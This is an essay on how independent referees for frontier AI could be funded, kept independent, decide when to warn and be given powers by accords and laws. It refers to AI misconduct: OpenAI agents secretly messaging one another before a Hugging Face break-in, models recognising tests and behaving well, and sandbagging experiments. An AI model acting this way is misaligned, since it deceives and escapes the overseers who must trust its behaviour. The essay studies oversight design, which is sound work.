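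Losing the supervisor changes the proposal a great deal. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and overturn its decisions, and most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to FINRA. Without such oversight and required membership, a body would depend on members who can leave, while certifying the auditors who judge them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body worked, and the companies have since had to give up one of the most important of those choices.

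*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against such a body. If Meta stayed out, the members would bear costs that a large competitor avoided, and they would be more tempted to relax the rules. The body could still do some good by making its members test in the same way and report incidents in the same form, but it should leave certifying the auditors to someone else.

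### A levy and an insurance policy

Koivula and Tlaie would have developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their 2025 figures, a leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Even the low end would cover continuous outside auditing, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at several million dollars a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate and have a protected way to report interference.

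This design comes closest of all these to what worked in Gujarat, and repeat checks and accuracy bonuses would be fairly easy to add. Its weak point is the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to set it up with the first contributions. As long as contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessor can threaten to stop paying. Either a legal duty to pay or several years' contributions paid in advance would remove that threat.

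Weil prefers to give the job to insurers, who lose money when they are wrong, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could hire the same experts as any verifier, charge more for a developer whose systems are hard to assess, and make cover depend on fixing faults. Car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid crashes. A verifier may gain clients by being lenient, but an insurer that underestimates ordinary risks to win clients has to pay for their accidents. Weil answers the objection that AI has too little history to insure by pointing out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before anyone had much record of losses.

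Insurance works badly for the largest disasters, as Weil accepts. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion to lose covers a developer that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion in damage, Weil's figure for what COVID-19 cost the United States. A premium that covered the whole risk would be $16 billion a year. But the insurer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. It has almost no financial reason to study that risk, and a developer could choose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions about it.

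Weil's remedies include making all frontier developers share the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American reactor operators already do, and requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and answer for false ones. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests, help to prevent catastrophes. This is true of the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, but less clearly true of a model that behaves well for years and becomes dangerous only when it is more capable. An insurer would be a good judge of everyday carelessness, but somebody whose concern isn't limited to capped losses has to look for the other dangers.

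### Governments and rivals

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, and no developer can take its business elsewhere. It can also repeat the same measurement for years. At the panel that Digital Watch recorded, Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the International AI Safety Report, described one such series from the UK AI Security Institute. In early 2025, its testers needed minutes to find a method that got past a new model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. With the latest models, they needed seven to ten hours.

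But political control replaces commercial pressure. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and turned them more towards national security. A government that hopes to attract AI investment, or that uses a developer's models in its armed forces, also has reasons to avoid an embarrassing finding. Or it may not want the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said in September that the companies should agree among themselves on what they wanted, adding that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Fixed budgets and terms of office that outlast an election would protect an institute from some of this.

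That month Musk widened his earlier idea of review by rivals. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. With Chinese testers involved, American companies would be less likely to quietly agree to go easy on each other, but every company would worry more about its secrets. Some people Curi spoke to thought the plan was unlikely because competition is so fierce. Peer ratings among nuclear operators worked partly because the operators seldom competed.

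Rivals could still be useful if they only looked for faults and left the judging to others. If a competitor finds a prompt that makes a model help with an attack, a neutral evaluator can run the same prompt to see whether it works, so the competitor's motives hardly matter. But if the competitor reports that it found nothing, no one can check that by repeating a single test, so its motives matter a great deal.

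### Checking the checkers

Most of these designs need someone to test the referee. Brundage proposes a PCAOB for AI, which could pay higher salaries than the government, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation, while remaining publicly accountable. AVERI plans to do some of this work in the meantime, but its only power would be "soft pressure". It would also need to be careful, since it would be assessing evaluators it works with in the same small field.

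The Gujarat trial suggests that such a body should first repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests without warning. Where there is no measurement to repeat, it could plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer could insert 50 invented violations into a copy of a developer's activity logs. If an evaluator finds 30, it probably misses around four in ten violations of that kind. Readers who knew that rate could judge the evaluator's next clean report much better. Planted faults can't show how often an evaluator would miss a danger nobody has thought of, but they would quickly expose a lazy or timid one.

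### Beliefs, marriages and job offers

An evaluator can refuse all company money and still not be neutral. In September, critics attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Critics also said the evaluators were too close to the companies they would police, a view Curi found among some White House officials and AI executives.

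Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that an employee had just left Anthropic to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well qualified to judge models.

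METR's point about the dates is a good answer for that investigation, but not for the next one. Someone whose spouse helps govern OpenAI should not lead another assessment of OpenAI, however honest they are, because readers can't confirm that the marriage made no difference. The small size of the field explains why such ties are common, but it doesn't make them harmless, and it is a reason to disclose them more fully.

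The complaint about effective altruism is harder to assess. People who expect AI to be dangerous may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of danger, just as people who expect to profit from it may read the same evidence as harmless. But a referee made up only of people with no opinion about AI risk would probably include few who understood it. Curi reports that AI systems are also evaluated by large contractors such as Booz Allen, whose head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations look only at performance. Using ordinary contractors instead of METR might therefore replace one set of assumptions with another.

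A referee can limit the effect of its staff's beliefs by fixing its warning threshold in advance and by asking a known sceptic to argue against its conclusions before it publishes them. Readers can also check whether it ever reaches conclusions that its own side dislikes. These safeguards work best when the evidence is public. When a developer has redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's, readers must rely mostly on their opinion of the people who saw it, so attacks on those people do more damage.

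Staff who move between evaluators and developers create conflicts of interest in both directions. Someone who arrives from a developer knows where to look for problems but may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares for a period, so even a recruit who is willing to sell may have to wait. The evaluator can keep that person off assessments of the former employer, and also of its close competitors, because a bad report on a competitor could raise the value of the shares.

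An evaluator who hopes to join a developer later may be a greater worry, because there is no record of that hope until the developer makes an offer, as Anthropic did to a member of METR's team. A referee could require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and could take those staff off the developer's assessment the same day. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want would also help, and staff would accept these periods more readily if the referee paid them for the wait.

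## When to sound the alarm, and to whom

Even an honest and independent referee will have to decide whether to warn while it is still unsure, because certainty will probably come only with an accident. But people will stop listening if the referee reports every suspicion.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 AI model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 270 alarms, about 30 per cent, are correct. Of the 1,730 models it doesn't flag, 20, or about 1.2 per cent, are dangerous.

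Most of the alarms are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An alarm still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to 30. But if a referee announced only that a model had failed a test with an 80 per cent detection rate, many readers would think the model was 80 per cent likely to be dangerous.

A referee could ask for a second test before warning anyone. This helps more if the two tests make their mistakes independently.

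| When the referee raises the alarm | Dangerous models flagged, out of 100 | Safe models flagged, out of 1,900 | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 80 | 190 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Either of two independent tests is positive | 96 | 361 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Two independent tests are both positive | 64 | 19 | 77% | 1.9% |
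| Two overlapping tests are both positive | 72 | 95 | 43% | 1.5% |

Requiring two independent positives makes an alarm much more likely to be right, at 77 per cent, but the referee catches only 64 per cent of the dangerous models. The last row is for tests that are not independent. The second test is assumed to flag 90 per cent of the dangerous models that the first one flagged, and half of the safe models that the first one flagged. A second positive then adds much less confidence than the referee might think.

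Two tests of the same model are rarely independent. A model that recognises one test and behaves well will probably recognise the next, and testers who lack the tools to bring out an ability in one test will lack them in another. False alarms repeat too. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the testers mistook honest models with odd habits for sandbaggers, and a second test that reacted to the same habits would have seemed to confirm the error. A referee learns more from a second source that goes wrong for different reasons, such as logs of the model's work or an engineer's account of using it.

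### A rule for warning

A simple rule is that the referee should warn when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that people could avoid by acting on the warning, and *C* is the cost of acting. This means that *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose a warning would lead a developer to delay a model, at a cost of $200 million. If the delay would avoid a $1 billion loss from a dangerous model, a warning is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20 per cent, and one positive test is enough. If the avoidable loss is $500 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and the referee should wait for a second independent positive. If the avoidable loss is $20 billion, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and even a model that has passed the test is worth delaying, because it still has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous.

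Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to sound the alarm, because one is worried about an expensive accident and the other about a catastrophe. No clean result from a test this inaccurate would reassure the second person, and arguing about the test won't settle their disagreement. Demanding overwhelming evidence before acting, as Brundage feared OpenAI would, means setting the rule's threshold near 100 per cent, which makes sense only if the avoidable loss is hardly bigger than the cost of a delay.

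Other disputes are about whether the loss is avoidable, or how harmful a delay would be. Someone who thinks a pause is pointless because Chinese developers would carry on may agree that the models are dangerous, and doubt only that stopping one company would prevent the harm. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon will see delay as very harmful. A referee has special knowledge of *p*, but not of how much a month's delay matters to society. It should publish its estimate of *p*, and a government or legislature should have most of the say over the threshold.

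The rule leaves out the harm a warning can do. It may tip off attackers or, if it proves false, make people take the next warning less seriously. If *q* is the chance that the recipient acts and *K* is the harm from warning that recipient, the referee should warn when *q*(*pL* − *C*) > *K*. Both *q* and *K* depend on who hears the warning. A private call to a company's security team does little harm, so a weak suspicion can justify it, but a public alarm needs much better evidence.

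### False alarms and missed ones

With the error rates above, a referee that tested 20 models a year would raise about two false alarms a year and a true one about every fifteen months, so people would probably stop listening.

In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Sirens had sounded well before it struck, but the US National Weather Service interviewed survivors and found that most had not taken shelter at the first warning. Many had heard the sirens so often without seeing a tornado that they waited for another sign, such as a second siren or the sight of the storm. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings were false then, about the same share as in the invented example. By the warning rule, that can be a sensible rate, because twenty minutes in a basement is a minor inconvenience. But the rule depends on people going to the basement, and each false alarm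 makes them a little less likely to go.

Missing a real danger can harm a warning body more than a false alarm does. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its military readiness for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had doubted that war was likely, and events seemed to prove him right. That October he again judged war unlikely, even as Egyptian and Syrian forces massed at the borders. The two countries attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. An official inquiry recommended Zeira's dismissal, and the government stopped relying so heavily on military intelligence for its assessments. Historians disagree about how much the spring alarm contributed to the October failure. But Zeira's earlier success probably earned his judgement more trust than one correct forecast deserved, and an AI referee that correctly plays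 down a few scares could also come to be trusted too much.

If a referee raises its threshold for sounding the alarm, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. It needs better tests to reduce both. It can, however, make false alarms less disruptive by using more than one level of warning, as weather forecasters do when they issue a "watch" before a "warning". At the early level, the referee might ask a developer only to rerun a test or keep certain logs. Publishing a record of past alarms and how each turned out would also help, because people could then see whether events it called "30 per cent likely" had happened about three times in ten.

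The top level of alarm is more effective when it is used rarely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secret systems, issued a warning about encryption in December 2026. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called the warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

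### Who should hear it first

The developer is usually the right first recipient. It can stop a test or switch off a model within minutes, and telling the developer reveals no secrets. But the developer may be slow to act on a warning. OpenAI accepted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The referee could also warn the board, which can overrule executives who want to keep to a release date. Directors who have received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. Few directors could judge a technical finding by themselves, though, so the referee would have to explain the written warning to them.

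Governments can do things no company can, such as alerting hospitals or asking an ally for help. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose what developers should report to whom. Governments would get everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks and safeguards, including evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, since a description of how a company makes its model safer may also help a rival make a better one.

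Kolt and colleagues think a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the authority and resources to respond, and be impartial. They suggest sending cyber and biological dangers to different specialist agencies, because no single body is likely to have all four qualities for every subject. That is sensible, but a referee would need to settle in advance which agency to alert about each kind of danger. Otherwise, a danger that combines hacking with loss of control, as the Hugging Face attack did, could pass between agencies while each decides whose job it is.

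Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to Ted Lieu's office. Under these rules, a report of the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving in May could have reached Washington more than a month before the break-in. But somebody would first have had to recognise that the messages were reportable, and an outside referee could make that judgement for the company.

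Other developers need warnings quickly because they run similar tests on similar models. They already cooperate a little. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems their own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it, which gives companies a reason to take part and prevents free-riding. This works well for routine lessons but could be a mistake for an urgent hazard, because a company that shares nothing may also be the least careful, and everyone else is safer if it knows about the hazard. A referee could send short hazard notices to all developers and reserve the technical detail for those who contribute.

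The public is not on Kolt and colleagues' list of recipients. A public alarm is disruptive and hard to take back, but sometimes so many people must act that there is no other way to reach them. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Thousands of such places would have to strengthen their own defences. But several signatories sell the models that cause the worry, or products that defend against such attacks, and a reader could reasonably wonder how much of the letter was marketing.

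The same doubt applies to a company's warnings about its own models. Five days after the letter, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would initially limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that the company was trying to reassure governments while preparing to sell shares to the public. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable can serve both purposes. A referee with nothing to sell could have told readers whether the threshold and the restriction were reasonable.

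Some alarms may also need to reach foreign governments. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) proposed a direct line between Washington and Beijing. It would probably help most after an accident. If an American company's runaway agents broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and an early call could prevent retaliation. A hotline is much less suited to reporting a new weapon-like capability, which neither government would want the other to have.

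The referee need not choose among these recipients if the order and timing are fixed beforehand. It might give the developer two days to respond to a serious finding, then take the matter to the board, and after a week to the government, unless people outside the company are in immediate danger. Going to the government would then be routine, so an evaluator that worried about keeping its access, as METR has, would not have to choose each time between giving a warning and staying on good terms with the developer.

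### A confidential line for staff

Warnings also have to reach the referee. A group of current and former OpenAI staff who went public with their concerns in 2024 wanted an anonymous way to take them to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise. A referee could provide one by running a confidential safety hotline. An engineer who saw something odd would describe it to a specialist, who could say whether it sounded serious, ask what records existed, and decide whether the referee should look at them.

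Calling a hotline would be easier than whistleblowing. Most people who notice a possible problem at work aren't sure it is one, and few will risk a career over a suspicion. They could call a hotline without accusing anyone. Its staff could also connect facts that the company had failed to connect. Before the Hugging Face attack, three short calls from different parts of OpenAI might have been enough for an outsider to see the pattern.

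Most calls would be false alarms, just as most positive tests are in the invented example. A call is still useful as a second source, because an engineer who saw a model misbehave at work can be wrong in different ways from a test. The main difficulty is protecting the caller's anonymity, which is harder in a small AI team than among airline pilots, so the referee may have to find the same fact in the company's records before mentioning it.

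### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had first intended.

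By then the public had known for three days that something was wrong. On 2 December the NSA had urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and had described the discoveries and the approach of quantum computers together as "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*). The two messages are compatible because spies can collect encrypted files now and read them years later, so the move can be urgent even if nobody can break the encryption today. But a hospital manager who read both could easily have been unsure whether to act this week or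 this year.

The timing made the confusion worse. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the new standards. In the same week, people heard that they should hurry to the new standards and that an AI model had found a way to attack them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the official warning referred to this research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the secret discovery from its American partner through classified channels, clarified a day later that it did not. The American agencies could have said so on the first day without revealing anything to an attacker.

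The lattice research shows how well a warning can go when outsiders are allowed to discuss it. Anthropic gave the results to several independent cryptographers two weeks before publication. Their Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day Anthropic published. The assessment explained that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards this way. The result still mattered because security would grow more slowly than expected if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way. The group recommended continuing the move while developing alternatives based on other mathematics. A reader with no training could learn from the assessment how worried to be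 and what to do.

No outside group published anything similar about the secret findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) acknowledges that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Others spoke publicly instead. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had received a briefing, and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods now in use, were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred a possible attack on certain elliptic curves from the methods that the NSA wanted removed. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller,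 2026) cited experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Any warning that tells people what to replace also reveals something about what is weak, so the secrecy was unlikely to be complete. Soghoian fears the vagueness will also lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and knocks important systems offline. In terms of the warning rule, hiding the algorithm's name made it harder to act, because organisations couldn't tell which systems to fix first.

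Still, secrecy about the method is easy to defend, and Anthropic had not been secretive by habit. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks that affected no system in real use. In November, the company consulted experts before publishing. It withheld the substance only in December, when the affected algorithms were in daily use. The company sensibly disclosed less as the possible harm from disclosure grew.

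An attacker would probably gain little from knowing when the discoveries were made, but without those dates nobody outside can judge whether the public heard in good time. A Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had been on hold since October. If the discoveries are that old, the warning took more than a month to reach the people who had to act on it.

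### Who should hold the right to publish

When disclosure carries risk, anyone who might control it has a reason to decide wrongly. A developer may call an embarrassing fact dangerous to keep it quiet. A referee may underestimate how much its report would help an attacker, or may want the attention that publishing brings.

A government can better judge what an enemy could do with a finding, but it isn't neutral either. The NSA is very good at keeping secrets and understanding cryptography, two of the qualities Kolt and colleagues look for. It falls short on impartiality, because a weakness that endangers Americans may also let the agency read other countries' messages. Reuters reports that the agency is considering a requirement that it see significant findings first, along with security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Sam Altman defended the government's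 role, saying that it rightly decides "who sees what when." He has a good case about the method of an attack, but that doesn't mean the government should also decide whether the public learns that the danger exists.

The right to publish could be split along that line. A referee should never need permission to say that it has raised an alarm, how likely and serious it thinks the danger is, and what people should do. This information can help an attacker slightly by showing that there is something worth looking for, but people at risk need it to protect themselves. Anyone who wants further details withheld should have to give a written reason, and the restriction should lapse on a set date unless an independent panel renews it.

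Security researchers already do something like this with faulty software. They tell the maker privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix the fault and a reason to hurry. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics is harder to handle, because no single company can fix it. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, and a panel could hardly keep the algorithm's name secret that long. It could review the restriction every few months and release the name once the most important systems were safe or attackers had probably guessed it. Some details, such as a recipe for a pathogen, should stay secret permanently.

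The Cryptography Incident Review Group is the closest thing to such a panel. Its 21 members, from universities and industry, serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosure. But Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group has not explained how it chooses cases or publishes its findings, or whether it has any formal authority. It could advise a company to disclose a discovery, but it has no evident way to require this.

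Members of a panel with real authority would have to see secret material, which could again compromise their independence. If they get their clearances from an agency whose silence they may have to criticise, that agency can revoke them. Before members see anything, their terms should state what they may say in public without asking permission and guarantee that they will not lose access for saying it.

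## What obliges companies to admit the referee and act on its warnings

A developer can make a referee useless by keeping it out, stopping it from speaking or ignoring its warnings. Preventing each of these takes a separate obligation, and a company can accept one without the others. Anthropic, for example, let METR in and let it publish its conclusions, but kept the right to redact the evidence, and METR could not make the company change anything in response.

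### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four things each company should have:

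- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and measures to keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they identify

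On paper, this commitment goes further than most of the laws that cover the same companies. An outside auditor reports to directors who can overrule the chief executive, and the directors make sure the problems are fixed. But the company doesn't have to share the auditor's findings with anyone outside, and it faces no penalty for breaking the commitment. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

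The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this task force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Each company is to hire its auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan reports that the companies only "aim" to convene the board committee by that January date.

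Under these deadlines, the auditor may arrive a month before there is any standard to audit against. If the auditor helped write the standards in January, it would spend the rest of the year judging its own work. A company could avoid this by leaving the drafting to its internal team, or by hiring one firm to advise and another to audit.

### Who counts as an auditor

The companies have promised to hire an auditor, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists six months and access to internal models, while another might pay a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks.

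Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment, as the article discloses. Her commercial interest shows more in her remedies than in her criticism. She recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would favor an established firm that is already accredited and could shut out a small group of researchers who know the models better. But anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord, and some of her other suggestions would burden her firm as much as its competitors. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, state what they left out, and submit to outside review.

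She also accepts that neither accountants nor AI researchers can do the whole job. Researchers know how a model might fail, and auditors know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. In an early attempt to combine the two, the American accountants' professional body and the insurer AIUC offer a joint package of a SOC 2 examination and quarterly technical tests of AI agents. SOC 2 is a security audit that METR itself has undergone in a limited form. Quarterly testing is frequent by auditing standards, but a frontier developer can replace its best model between tests.

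### The case for self-policing

Trump argues for a voluntary accord on the grounds that the companies have too much to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, predicting that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He called the accord "morally binding". He also sees AI as a race with China with a winner and a loser, so he considers anything that slows American companies a danger too. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made a more modest case, describing the accord as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations".

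Expectations can put some pressure on companies. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have to explain this to the White House, and to five competitors that may have kept their word. Recent evidence also suggests that developers sometimes stop without an order. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But OpenAI was then under intense scrutiny because of the Hugging Face attack, so its restraint is weaker evidence of how companies will behave once that scrutiny fades.

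Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defends the accord for a different reason. He told the same reporters that it balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open. Narayanan's point is a good reason to keep detailed test procedures out of the law, since today's tests will soon be obsolete. But it gives little reason to leave the audit itself voluntary, because companies can be required to admit an auditor without being committed to a particular test.

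The bigger gap in Trump's argument is that a company at risk of ruin will take care to avoid ruin but has much less reason to avoid harm that mostly falls on other people. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" while the companies' interests might differ from the public's. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Each company will monitor itself and hire its own auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but they have not agreed to police each other, and none gained a right to inspect another.

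### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report an incident within 72 hours. New York has already opened registration for these companies.

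Neither law obliges a developer to admit a referee. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they were involved before a release, but a company that barely uses them can say so without breaking any rule. The whistleblower protections cover only the developer's own employees, so an evaluator from METR working in the developer's office depends on whatever the access contract allows.

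The duty to report incidents may also begin too late. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would probably not have met that definition, and it is debatable whether the break-in itself would have. A company could therefore conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report until well after a referee would have wanted to warn someone.

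SB 53 does offer one way to enforce voluntary promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If a company copied its White House promises into that framework, these "morally binding" commitments would become legally enforceable. But a company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less.

The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million too, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers ($500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day). If reporting a problem would cause a delay that costs a developer $200 million, a $1 million fine for not reporting it, even if certain, would not change the developer's decision, though the damage to its reputation might.

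Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and most of which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. That is a long wait in this industry, but from then on these developers can't refuse an audit. The value of the audit will depend on how much the auditor may see and who reads the report. Requiring an audit also doesn't by itself require the developer to fix what the auditor finds.

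### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice sets out one way to comply, and developers who sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for suitable evaluators but can't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work.

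Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but later promised in Washington to have an external auditor. If Meta keeps that promise, it will have accepted from Trump something close to what it rejected in the EU code.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model within the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If complying meant a delay that cost €200 million, that company would have a financial reason to comply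 if it thought the chance of the full fine was above about 13 per cent.

The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and they may achieve little if officials hesitate to use them. A European order would also apply only to the European market. It could keep a model from customers in Paris, but it couldn't directly stop an American company from using the same model in its own offices in San Francisco, where problems may start.

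| Instrument | Must the developer admit a referee? | Whom can the referee tell? | Must the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the developer's board | Promised, with no penalty |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | The law gives outside assessors no right to speak | It must follow its own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The law gives outside assessors no right to speak | It must report serious incidents |
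| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | At least the developer, through the audit | The duty to be audited doesn't by itself require this |
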